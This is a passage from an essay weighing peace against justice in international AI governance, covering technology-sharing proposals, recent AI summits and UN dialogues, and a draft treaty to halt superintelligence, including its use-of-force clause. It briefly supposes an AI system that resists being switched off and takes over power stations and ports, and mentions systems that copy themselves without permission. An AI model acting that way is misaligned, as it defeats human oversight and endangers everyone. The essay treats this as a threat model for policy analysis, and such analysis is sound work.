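Bailliet, a law professor at the University of Oslo, called peace the fundamental value that international law exists to serve. She placed herself in the tradition of Kelsen, who had advised patience, and of the American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn. In *World Peace Through World Law* (1958), Clark and Sohn proposed to disarm the world, give the International Court of Justice compulsory jurisdiction, and move the main responsibility for peace from the Security Council to the General Assembly. Bailliet also reported a worry that international law has split into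 separate fields, such as trade law and human rights law, whose experts lose sight of shared aims like peace.

That is a practical reason to consider peace, and it doesn't depend on any theory of value. But it doesn't show that peace ranks above every other aim. Bailliet also cited Lauterpacht, who wanted international law both to establish peace and to protect fundamental human rights, so Lauterpacht's view supports having two purposes better than it supports having one.

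Chibundu thought the search for a single purpose was misguided, and pointed out that nobody asks what single purpose a national legal system serves. He argued that law responds to particular problems and that its priorities change with them. He said the independence of states dominated the first four decades of the United Nations, and the claims of individuals gained ground later, after power had shifted among states. Like Müller, he was suspicious of people who treat their own preferences as universal law, and he saw the rise of populism in the West as a reminder that elites cannot create a universal standard alone.

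Chibundu's account is the most accurate of the three as a description of international law, but it is less useful to someone who has to decide. A delegate who learns that the Charter has many purposes, and that history has favoured different ones at different times, still does not know whether to accept a safer treaty that is less fair. Shifts of power may explain which purpose prevails, but they do not show that it *should* prevail, and the three states would welcome letting power settle the question.

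## 2011 to 2026: claims to share in new technologies, including AI

Steven Ratner left the distribution of wealth and technology out of thin justice, so his test offers little to the dozen states if their complaint is that they will never share in what the three have. Allen Buchanan, with the lawyer Tony Cole and the political scientist Robert Keohane, had already addressed that kind of complaint in *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation* (2011), which concerns medicines, phones and drugs that might improve memory. Diplomats now make similar arguments about AI.

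### When slow diffusion is unjust

Buchanan, Cole and Keohane did not expect philosophers to agree on a theory of justice soon, so they started from a claim that most theories support, that extreme deprivation is presumptively unjust when people neither chose nor deserved it. Such deprivation includes hunger, unsafe water, serious preventable disease and the constant threat of violence that civilians face in a war zone. If a cheap technology could relieve it but reaches poor people only after twenty years, the delay is a matter of justice.

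The three also wanted to cover people who are not poor. If most workers took a drug that sharpens memory and communication, and employers reorganized their firms around them, someone who could not afford the drug would be in much the same position as a wheelchair user outside a courthouse that has only stairs. She might live comfortably, but she would be shut out of the most important forms of cooperation in her society. A technology can also give one group enough political influence to dominate the rest. Women in the United States suffered an injustice when they could not vote, even though some of them lived well.

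Buchanan and his co-authors doubted that governments could prevent these injustices by banning technologies that would widen inequality. Nobody can reliably predict an innovation's effects, so a ban might stop something that would have helped the worst off. Research also moves to countries with looser rules, as happened with gene therapy and embryonic stem cell research. They concluded that institutions should mainly try to spread useful technologies faster.

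### An institute that could override patents

A patent lets a company charge far more for a product than it costs to make. Suppose a malaria treatment costs $2 to produce and its maker charges $40 in a country where few patients can pay that. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane proposed a treaty body, the Global Institute for Justice in Innovation, which would respond in stages:

1. The institute puts the drug on a watchlist and tells the company privately.
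2. If access does not improve, the institute issues a public warning.
3. The head of the institute announces a plan to license the drug, takes comments for perhaps 45 or 60 days, and submits a proposal to the institute's assembly.
4. If the assembly approves, the company has a last chance to change its policy.
5. The country's own government may then issue a compulsory licence, which lets other firms make the drug without the company's consent.

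Competition between those firms should push the price towards $2. The licence would last one to ten years and apply only where the drug was spreading too slowly, so the company would keep its monopoly in rich countries. The institute would compensate the company from its members' contributions, because a royalty on each sale would raise the price again. The three wanted the payment to be large enough not to discourage research on the diseases of the poor, but smaller than the full monopoly profit, which would reward the pricing that the institute was meant to stop. They left the formula to the institute.

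Buchanan and his colleagues expected compulsory licences to be rare, because a company that feared losing its monopoly would lower its price first. Their proposed institute would also offer prizes, research grants and longer patents for innovations that helped disadvantaged people, but they trusted the threat of compulsory licences more than these rewards. Thomas Pogge had proposed that drug developers could voluntarily give up ordinary patent rights in return for payments from an international fund, in proportion to the disease their drugs prevented. Buchanan and his colleagues doubted that companies would rely on such payments, because rich countries had a poor record of funding development aid. In 1970 the UN General Assembly had set these countries a target of 0.7 percent of national product, and 37 years later only five small European countries exceeded it. Their own institute would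 face the same funding problem to some extent, because it would need a large reserve for compensation.

The assembly might have 32 members: eight each from industrialized countries, developing countries, charities and innovating firms. Immediate licensing would require a supermajority overall and a majority in three of the four groups. If the supermajority were two-thirds, or 22 votes, developing countries and charities would together have 16. They would need six more, including at least five from either the industrialized countries or the firms. No group would have a veto. An appeals tribunal would check that the institute had followed its procedures. A state that threatened to cut aid to a country for using a licence would face penalties.

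These safeguards deal with much of what companies had disliked about the seabed convention's compulsory sales of technology. Even so, the people who proposed the institute admitted that it would be a "hard sell" for patent-holders, and fifteen years later no government has created it.

The scheme also fits AI poorly. Most countries lack the computer chips, electricity and skilled staff needed for AI, as well as the trained models themselves, which companies can keep secret without a patent. According to a footnote in the proposal, the institute might pay extra for unpublished knowledge needed to make a product. For AI, these payments would have to become the main part of the scheme. Nobody could reliably take back a copied model after a five-year licence expired.

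### Five arguments for a universal claim

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that advanced technology belongs to the world, by which they mean that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from it. The argument covers technologies that could transform many areas of life and do enormous good, as electricity did and as AI may. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies to which it would apply. The paper introduces the argument with two contrasting cases. The Chamberlen family of London invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations, while women and babies whom the instrument might have saved died in childbirth. In 1959, Volvo let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt without paying.

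Their first argument is about human rights. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. Soviet delegates wanted to add that science should serve "the cause of peace". Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rely on the idea that people are entitled to what a minimally decent life requires, which is narrower than the full list of rights in international law. If a technology is the only way to provide this, or the best feasible one, people have a claim to it. For example, the owner of a drug that stops an epidemic may have no right to withhold it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that AI is not yet necessary for most basic rights, that the duty to help people usually falls first on states, and that the claim ends once everyone's basic needs are met.

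Their second argument, from beneficence, has no such upper limit. Many philosophers think a duty to always do the most good demands too much, so Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use a weaker principle: if you can do something extraordinarily good at little cost to yourself, you ought to do it. Building advanced AI is expensive, but they reply that we should judge the cost relative to the gain. That reply brings back much of the problem of demanding too much. A company that gave up $10 billion to create benefits worth $1 trillion would be giving up only 1 percent of the gain, but it could still go bankrupt. The argument is stronger once a system exists and serving another user costs little.

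The third argument starts from the luck of where a person is born. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than a child born in a rich country. If it is unfair for people to be worse off through no fault of their own, those who can reduce this gap have some responsibility to do so, whoever caused it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh propose technology rather than money as the remedy because technology shapes a country's prospects for decades, and because governments are not transferring enough money anyway. They recognize that many people find the luck of birth unfair without accepting a duty to correct it. Nagel, for one, thinks such demands of fairness arise only among people who share a state.

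The two authors also base their argument on what they call the global tree of knowledge. Modern AI depends on the logic of Leibniz and Boole, on publicly funded research and education, and on the work of miners and electricians around the world. Those who profit from this common stock, they argue, owe something to the people who built and still maintain it. Nozick had objected to such arguments that if your neighbours set up a loudspeaker and take turns entertaining the street, you do not owe them a day's work just because you enjoyed listening from your window. But AI companies differ from the listener because they collect public knowledge on an industrial scale to sell what they make from it.

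It is harder to show that *everyone* has contributed, including young children and the inhabitants of remote islands. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest that humanity might own the earth's natural resources in common, which would give even non-contributors a share. Their other argument is that each person's contribution is impossible to trace. That is a good practical reason to share widely, but it doesn't show that each person is owed something.

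Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's last argument concerns the world economy. Many philosophers think principles of distributive justice apply to it because it involves cooperation on a vast scale, governments enforce its rules, and people cannot avoid their effects. The argument does not need the strongest version of this view, since an economy in which about 650 million people go hungry fails even the weaker standards that Cohen and Sabel defend. But unfair trade rules seem to be a reason to reform trade before providing free AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that wealthy states bear much of the responsibility, but argue that part of it passes to those who control technology when states fail to act.

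Together the arguments support a more modest claim than the phrase "belongs to the world" suggests, and stronger considerations can outweigh it. The paper rejects only a right to *exclusive* benefit, so inventors may still deserve a larger share than others. It does not specify how much each person is owed, or whether people should receive it through free services, subsidies, payments from AI profits or, where prices are low enough, ordinary sales. It also does not try to settle the separate question of whether people should have a say in how the technology is governed.

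### Sharing benefits without spreading danger

Someone who puts peace first can object that spreading a technology with military uses also spreads the means of war. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and the United States provided heavy water for it. India used plutonium from that reactor in the nuclear device it exploded in 1974. AI may be harder to contain, because people can copy software at almost no cost. A model that helps a hospital's staff find and repair flaws in its network can also help an attacker find them.

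Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give the best reply in a short passage on technologies that can do both great good and great harm. They accept that some restrictions on sharing knowledge may be necessary in such cases, but developers can still deliver the benefits through tools and services that improve people's lives without the same risk. On this view, a clinic in Malawi has a claim to diagnostic help, but not necessarily to a copy of the model that provides it.

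Invented figures can illustrate how much the reply establishes. Suppose that giving every country a copy of a powerful model would save 500,000 lives, while offering them services based on it would save 450,000. Handing out copies would also create a 1 percent chance of an attack that killed 10 million people, or 100,000 expected deaths. Copies would then save 400,000 lives on balance, fewer than the services would if they carried no such risk. Either option would be far better than sharing nothing. The danger is a reason to keep the model under control, but it doesn't justify withholding its benefits. Even someone who gave peace lexical priority could support the services, as long as they did not make war more likely.

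Providing real services would carry some risk, since people can misuse a model through a website too. The provider can at least watch for misuse and close an account, which nobody can do with a copy of the model. The power to close an account also raises a concern about justice, because a government whose hospitals and tax offices run on another country's AI may hesitate to oppose that country on anything. Rainer Forst could call this dependence domination even if the service were excellent and free.

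Concentrating the technology may also threaten peace. A state with a large lead could use it to coerce others, and a rival that expected this might attack before the lead became decisive. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention preventing domination as a further argument for wide access, but do not develop it. It is unclear whether concentration or wide access is more dangerous, and the answer probably differs between technologies. Sharing services is therefore a good answer to the objection that universal benefit must mean universal access to weapons, but it leaves the providers in control, and many governments in AI diplomacy have asked for more than shared services.

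### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The first of a series of international AI summits was mainly about safety. Britain hosted it at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and invited governments and companies. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Several countries then set up institutes to test such models.

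The emphasis had changed by the Paris summit in February 2025, which France called the AI Action Summit. Chesterman reports that many attendees thought it was more like a trade show than a forum for managing AI. About sixty countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation. The British government thought the statement did too little on global governance and the harder questions of national security, and only this objection resembles a peace-first one.

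India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the first in the series to be held in a developing country. The United States, China and more than eighty other countries endorsed a declaration that favoured wider access to AI resources, but its measures were voluntary. Since the Bletchley summit, access had replaced catastrophic risk as the main theme. This was only partly a move from peace to justice, because wider access can mean a fair share for poor countries or more customers for AI companies.

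Most states had no part in the earlier rule-making. In 2024 a UN advisory body on AI looked at seven leading governance initiatives that were not global. It found that only the seven rich countries of the G7 belonged to all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in the developing world, belonged to none. The G7 still decides who joins its discussions. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), its leaders invited executives from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to a working lunch on AI at Évian in June 2026. France also involved five partner countries, among them India and Kenya, but most governments had no part in the discussion.

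Global Partners Digital points out in *UN AI Governance* that people in developing countries are among those most exposed to harm from AI but have had the least influence over its rules. For them, being left out affects safety as well as fairness.

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

UN members agreed to widen participation in September 2024, when they adopted the Global Digital Compact, which committed them to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. The General Assembly set up both by consensus in August 2025, in a resolution that confined them to non-military uses of AI. This limit made agreement easier, but it formally excluded the military uses that most worry people who put peace first. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members over American opposition.

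The panel, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, published its first report in July. Both sides can cite it. Tanner and colleagues note its finding that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, leaving about 10 percent for all other countries. The panel also found that the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. It warned that policymakers who wait for clear evidence may get it too late to act. Its leaders declined to recommend policies because they feared politicizing the evidence.

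Delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026 for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Over six months of preparation, governments, companies, researchers and campaigners had made more than 1,500 submissions. Governments were the only group to rank building up countries' AI capacity first, and most of the other groups ranked safety first. Governments may still take the dangers seriously. Representatives of poor countries presumably see investment as what they can get from such a meeting, whereas safety researchers are not responsible for developing a national economy.

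At the opening, Secretary-General António Guterres called both for more access for the billions of people who cannot use AI and for any future agreement to put safety first, especially the safety of children, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). He also renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons.

Other participants divided roughly as follows:

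- The South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), from an organization of developing countries, stressed financing, capacity-building and measurable progress.
- Two networks of civil society groups from developing countries asked the meeting to redress injustices in the way AI is developing, as Third World Network reported.
- The European Union, Australia and Uruguay referred to international human rights law in their statements. The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, and China did not mention human rights in theirs.
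- The United States emphasized adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty.

The legal scholars Yohannes Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns drew the contrast over human rights in EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). They also found that the statements contained very little about a forum that could keep AI from becoming a risk to peace or security. They thought universal access to AI was the only recurring theme that might produce commitments. "Safety" at the Dialogue mostly meant protecting users and children, and few governments discussed war, so the Dialogue did not really set peace against justice.

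In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Global Network Initiative objects to the assumptions that more AI is always desirable and that a country with little of it simply has a shortage. It argues that talk of capacity gaps can obscure who profits when a risky technology spreads. Spreading a technology does not always serve justice. A government that buys AI to watch its citizens, for example, gains access to the technology but may leave those citizens worse off. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh would agree, since they defend a claim to benefit from the technology and want human rights to limit how people use it.

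The meeting produced no binding commitments. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, later published a summary of four areas of emerging agreement, listed in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. These were that AI has great promise if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access; that gaps in computing power, data and skills determine who can develop and govern it; that human rights, especially the protection of children, matter at every stage; and that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

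For the dispute over sharing, the most important part of the summary is its distinction between access and capacity. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that the co-chairs emphasised moving towards the ability to develop, shape and govern AI, particularly in developing countries. A service provided by a foreign company gives people access without giving their country that ability. Such a service is therefore the safest way to share a dangerous model, but it does the least to meet this demand. However, much useful capacity carries little danger. A country can train regulators, build data systems for clinics and adapt smaller models to local languages without possessing the most powerful models.

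In October 2026 the president of the General Assembly appointed ambassadors from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to lead the second Dialogue, which will meet in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027. The panel has a three-year mandate, but members have so far authorized no later sessions of the Dialogue.

### China and the United States on access

China presents itself as the champion of countries that want a larger share. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the Shanghai conference where China also released a plan for global AI governance. An analysis in Just Security describes this emphasis on multilateral cooperation as a direct response to American export controls. In November 2025, a group of mostly Chinese experts argued for a UN-centred system in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), produced by the Beijing-based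 World Internet Conference. They argued that cross-border risks need common rules, and that states leave less room for cooperation when they pursue strategic advantage through export controls.

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization on July 16, 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders, and gives the organization's aim as AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. It will be based in Shanghai and independent of the UN. In a discussion summarized by Tanner and colleagues, policy experts noted that no Western country and few African ones had joined. They thought the organization was largely for appearances, and that China had done more to build capacity abroad by releasing open models, which anyone can download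 and adapt.

Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the UN panel, made a similar case for open models in Geneva. According to Xinhua, he argued that they let developing countries adapt the technology to local needs. Open models bring those countries closer to real capacity than a foreign service does. This form of sharing also worries a peace-first critic most, because the developer cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

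China has restricted some AI exports of its own since August 2020, when it revised its export-control catalogue. The revision required companies to get a licence to export certain technologies for speech recognition and for personalized recommendations based on data analysis. At the time, the American government was pressing ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, to sell the app's US business, and the revision meant a sale might need Beijing's approval.

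Such controls protect Chinese companies' secrets and give Beijing a say in their foreign deals. They also make it harder for China to condemn export controls in principle, so the argument between the two powers is partly about whose controls are reasonable.

The United States more openly treats access as a matter of national advantage. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. The United States limits sales of advanced chips to China and offers American technology to partners. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a non-binding initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Pax Silica had 24 signatories by the end of a second summit in June 2026. By then, 35 countries, including the United States, had also signed a related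 statement in favour of AI-led growth.

American officials can defend selective access as putting peace first, because it keeps the strongest systems from a military rival. But countries then receive the benefits because they are useful partners rather than because their people need them, and even partners cannot be sure the benefits will continue. After the US government held up the release of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, many Pax Silica signatories sought reassurance that they could keep using the leading American models. Where American models were too expensive or hard to obtain, some companies used Chinese models instead or combined the two.

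## 2021 to 2026: what each priority would change in an AI safety treaty

Most arguments about sharing AI concern systems that do what their makers intend. Some researchers fear that a much more capable system would not do so, and that people could not stop it. Several groups have designed treaties or agencies to prevent this, and whether peace or justice comes first affects nearly every clause in them.

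### Losing control of AI is not a war

The peace-first view easily covers some dangers from AI, such as a government that might use AI to attack its neighbour, or bomb a rival's data centres because it feared falling behind. It covers loss of control less easily. Suppose a company trains a system that pursues goals nobody intended and resists being switched off. The system takes over power stations and ports, and a billion people die as food and electricity run out. If peace means only the absence of armed conflict, this would not count as a breach of peace, because no state or armed group attacked anyone.

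In 2021 Elias Carayannis and John Draper classed loss of control over AI as a kind of war. In *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, they considered the risk that a state might use a superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) to fight for world domination, or that the system might fight on its own behalf. They proposed a treaty in which states would end their wars and renounce new ones, with a separate convention on cyberweapons and AI. Governments that no longer feared attack would have less reason to race to build superintelligence. But a company that loses control of a system by accident hasn't broken a promise of peace, and calling the result a war doesn't establish which systems a government should stop companies from building.

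The UN Charter offers another route, because the Security Council may act against any "threat to the peace" and decides for itself what counts as one. In September 2014 it found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa threatened international peace and security, even though there was no aggressor. The Council still drew some connection to armed conflict, warning that the outbreak could cause unrest and undo the recovery of countries that had recently come out of civil war. It could make a similar argument about an AI system out of control, which might bring down governments or lead a frightened rival to attack.

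This extension creates problems for anyone who puts peace first. In 2014 the Council asked for medical help and open borders, but finding a threat to the peace can also lead to sanctions and military action. Counting more dangers as threats to the peace therefore creates more occasions to fight in its name. And if every cause of mass death is such a threat, the peace-first view becomes hard to distinguish from Buchanan's view that institutions must protect people against the gravest dangers to life.

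It seems clearer to treat survival as a condition of both peace and justice, since the dead can have neither. Both camps can accept this without agreeing on which goal matters more. But the condition is easy to abuse. As with peace, if survival always took priority over justice, even a tiny reduction in the danger would justify any injustice. The political theorist Michael Walzer's account of "supreme emergency" in war suggests a stricter test, which allows ordinary limits to be overridden only when a danger is both imminent and exceptionally horrifying. Human extinction is horrifying enough to qualify, but people who study AI disagree about whether it is imminent, or likely at all.

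### Agencies, red lines and a ban

Early proposals were mostly for agencies. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, described four:

- a commission to build expert agreement about opportunities and risks
- an organization to set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance
- a partnership of governments and companies to give poorer societies access to advanced AI
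- a joint project for safety research

The UN's scientific panel now does much of the first job. The four models also show how far keeping the peace can be separated from sharing benefits. In a table that matches functions to goals, Ho and colleagues judged that monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips would help with geopolitical dangers but do nothing to spread useful technology. They judged that wider access would help spread benefits and might also make AI safer. More speculatively, they suggested that offering access could persuade states to join a safety regime, as the ozone fund had helped persuade states to join the Montreal Protocol.

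Other people have asked for red lines, meaning bans on particular uses or behaviours of AI. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures called on governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. Their examples included putting AI in command of nuclear weapons and building systems that can copy themselves without permission. A red line works like a side constraint, since nobody weighs it against other goals, and it gives no state a special status. Red lines are easier to apply to uses than to abilities, because a government can decide never to let AI launch a missile but may not learn that a system can copy itself until someone has built it.

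In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues therefore proposed to stop dangerous systems before anyone trains them. The halt might last decades, until researchers know how to make such systems safe. Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. They acknowledge that experts disagree and that many put the chance of extinction at around 10 percent, but they consider even that far too high.

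### The 2025 draft, clause by clause

The draft treaty limits training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they take. It bans runs above 10²⁴ operations, requires approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and does not restrict smaller ones. The ban would have covered some models that already existed in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Countries could keep such models but could not train them much further.

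A fixed limit becomes less effective as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 without exceeding the limit after about fifteen months. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and it forbids countries from funding, teaching or publishing such research. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

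**Control of chips.** Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and place it in a declared facility. Private owners could keep their chips. Countries outside the agreement normally could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Members could buy the machines only if both the United States and China approved.

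**Verification.** American and Chinese inspectors would have to be present at every run that needs approval, and either side could refuse it. Other monitoring methods include cameras, power measurements and devices that could switch chips off remotely. Inspectors could demand entry to a suspected secret site within 24 hours, and people who reported violations could receive asylum. To check compliance with the research ban, American and Chinese officials would interview scientists who had worked on restricted subjects.

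An executive council, initially the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus, so either country could veto a surprise inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues expect each country's intelligence agencies to make up for this by watching the other country. The council could also amend the agreement for every member, while the other members could only make recommendations. The United States had objected to a similar power in the seabed treaty, where a majority of states held it.

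Enforcement of the agreement starts with sanctions, visa bans and appeals to the Security Council. As a last resort, any member could use sabotage or military force to stop the development of superintelligence anywhere.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. An AI agreement with the same exit would be more dangerous, because a country could leave with its data centres already built. The draft reduces this danger by letting the council cap chip production and consider the risk of withdrawal before it approves sales of chip-making machines. A country that left would also lose access to chips, and it would still be subject to the main prohibition because the clause on force applies to non-members too. This is a large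 departure from the principle that a treaty binds only the states that consent to it.

### A narrow treaty and a universal one

Neither Buchanan nor Ratner has assessed a treaty on superintelligence, so this comparison applies their published views to two invented drafts. Under the narrow treaty, the United States and China limit their training runs, inspect each other and keep advanced chips from everyone else. They can sign it in six months. Under the universal treaty, nearly every country accepts the same limits and has a say in changing them. Countries with advanced AI provide the others with services based on it and pay for safe local uses, such as diagnostic systems in clinics. This treaty takes six years to negotiate.

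Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe from AI is 1 percent without a treaty, 0.4 percent under the narrow treaty and 0.1 percent under the universal one. The narrow treaty helps less because other countries keep working on AI. Adding up the yearly risks gives these rough totals:

| Path | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow treaty only | 4.3% | 8.3% |
| Universal treaty only | 6.4% | 7.4% |
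| Narrow treaty, then the universal one after six years | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| Narrow treaty that collapses after five years | 7.3% | 17.3% |

If delegates can sign only one of the treaties, the narrow one is safer for the first seventeen years, and the universal one is safer after that. Signing the narrow treaty first and widening it later is better than either. But this assumes that the United States and China will still want to widen the treaty once it is signed, and that the countries left out will wait.

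The three views would judge the main clauses roughly as follows:

| Clause | Peace-first view | Buchanan's view | Thin justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Every state that could start a war or build the dangerous systems | May start small if it protects everyone's basic rights and outsiders can check its work | No equal right to join |
| Privileges | Whatever lowers the danger | Only those that protecting basic rights requires | Acceptable if they do not interfere with basic rights |
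| Inspection | As intrusive as rivals need to trust each other | The same, if inspectors respect the rights of the people they question | The same as Buchanan's |
| Enforcement | Force only if it makes disaster less likely | Force to prevent mass killing, with penalties for misuse | A presumption against force that only basic rights can overcome |
| Benefits | As much as it takes to win cooperation | Help for people who lack what a decent life requires, and some protection against exclusion | None beyond what basic rights require |

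All three views support a treaty between the United States and China, and none requires delegates to wait for a perfectly fair one. They also agree about most inspections, but they differ over the clause on interviews. If a scientist in an authoritarian country told a foreign inspector about a secret project, her own government might imprison her. The draft lets officials from a scientist's home country oversee the interview, which may discourage misconduct by the foreign inspectors but would do little to encourage her to speak freely. Someone who gives peace lexical priority could accept the risk to her for a small gain in information. Buchanan's and Ratner's views would require the inspectors to offer her real protection or find another method. The draft's promise of asylum is a first step toward that protection.

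The views differ more over how to share benefits. A peace-first treaty would give the most help to the countries with the most power to cause trouble, so a country with a chip industry could ask for far more than Malawi could. Buchanan's work on the spread of innovations implies nearly the opposite, because Malawi's people are more likely to lack what a decent life requires. Ratner's standard requires no special help for either country unless the treaty itself harms basic rights, for example by cutting off chips that a hospital depends on.

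A government that puts peace first might still have to be generous. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without restraining anyone else, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The narrow treaty therefore needs help from the countries it leaves out, and some of them could bargain as China and India did over the ozone layer. The draft offers them security and continued use of chips under supervision. It does not entitle them to use other countries' models, and it has no fund for the poor.

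### Who may keep advanced systems

The 2025 draft is much fairer than the treaty that the three states with the dangerous technology offered. Its limit on new training also applies to American and Chinese companies, and inspectors would enter their data centres. The two countries would also bear most of the costs, since they have most of the chips and the executive council funds the agreement.

The draft leaves two other kinds of inequality in place. A halt preserves any lead that exists when it begins, because companies may keep using their existing models. Countries would also have unequal power under the treaty. If Brazil wanted to train a medical model above the limit, it would need an exemption, which the United States and China could each veto. Those two countries could also agree to switch off chips in Brazil if they could not verify how people were using them. Forst would call that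 power domination even if they never used it.

A peace-first defender has good reasons for letting companies keep existing models. Anyone can copy the open ones, so nobody could reliably collect them, and governments would be slower to sign an agreement that made them give up their best systems. Handing the closed models to everyone would make matters worse. The companies may also need advanced systems to test safeguards or to defend against attackers who ignore the rules. Someone who puts justice first can accept all these reasons and still object to the companies keeping all the income or deciding alone what everyone else may build.

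Making the privilege permanent is harder to defend. The draft allows the council to admit new members but doesn't require it to, and the agreement lasts until the danger has passed, which the council would presumably judge. A fairer version would give other regions seats by a fixed date. It could also put the strongest existing models under joint supervision and require their owners to sell services based on them at cost. These terms probably wouldn't make the agreement less safe. The main objection is that the two countries might refuse them, but the other countries can't know whether they would refuse without pressing for these terms.

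Buchanan's theory supports asking for such terms, because it offers no justification for a privilege that protects nobody's basic rights. Thin justice does not require them, so an agreement run by two countries could pass Ratner's test if it prevented a catastrophe and respected basic rights. This seems to be a weakness of the test when a treaty might last for decades, since people with no vote have little protection if the council later abuses its power.

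Inspections could also be unequal. The draft would let sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence data centres, give inspectors less physical access. Scher and colleagues concede that countries may see this as unfair. The exception would help the largest military powers most, and a secret project would be most attractive at the sites where inspectors have the least access.

### Using force to stop a training run

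The draft allows a member to attack if it has "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence or is about to. The attack must be necessary and proportionate. The attacker must state its purpose publicly, may not annex territory or seek a change of government, and must stop once the danger is over. Scher and colleagues argue that other treaties leave such threats implicit, and that spelling them out makes them better deterrents and harder to misuse.

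The argument for deterrence is reasonable. A government that believes superintelligence would give it control of the world may not care about sanctions, but it has less reason to build a data centre it expects to lose. The threat could then prevent both the catastrophe and the war.

But the threat has a weak legal basis. The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Treaty members could not make an attack on a non-member lawful by agreeing among themselves that it was not aggression, because the Charter overrides other treaties. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from building a nuclear weapon, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

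The draft also requires too little evidence for an attack, because it presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission aims at superintelligence. An attacker could cite that presumption against a country that never joined and was training a large model to design medicines. The executive council would review the attack afterwards, but it acts by consensus, so the United States and China could apparently each block a finding against their own strikes. That veto makes the review much weaker than Buchanan's accountability regime.

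Whether an attack would make people safer depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose a nuclear-armed state is secretly training a system that has a 2 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people. An air strike would have a 50 percent chance of stopping the project and a 5 percent chance of starting a war that kills 1 billion.

- The strike prevents 80 million expected deaths (2 percent of 8 billion, halved).
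- It causes 50 million (5 percent of 1 billion).

The strike saves 30 million lives on balance. But if the system had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, the strike would prevent only 40 million expected deaths and would do more harm than good. The harm and the benefit are equal at 1.25 percent. Intelligence agencies could not tell 1 percent from 2 percent, and AI experts' estimates differ by far more than that.

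A milder option also changes the comparison. Suppose cyber sabotage has only a 30 percent chance of stopping the project but a 0.2 percent chance of starting the war. It would prevent 48 million expected deaths and cause 2 million, for a net saving of 46 million lives, more than the air strike. This supports the draft's requirement to try other measures first and gives governments a reason to develop measures that are unlikely to start a war.

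If peace means only the absence of armed conflict and has lexical priority, the peace-first view forbids any government to launch the strike, however likely the system is to kill everyone, because the strike makes war more likely and loss of control is not a war. Few people would accept this conclusion. If a defender of the view instead counts loss of control as a threat to peace, the view permits the strike whenever it lowers the total danger. The view then offers no special protection against starting a war, which was one of the main attractions of putting peace first.

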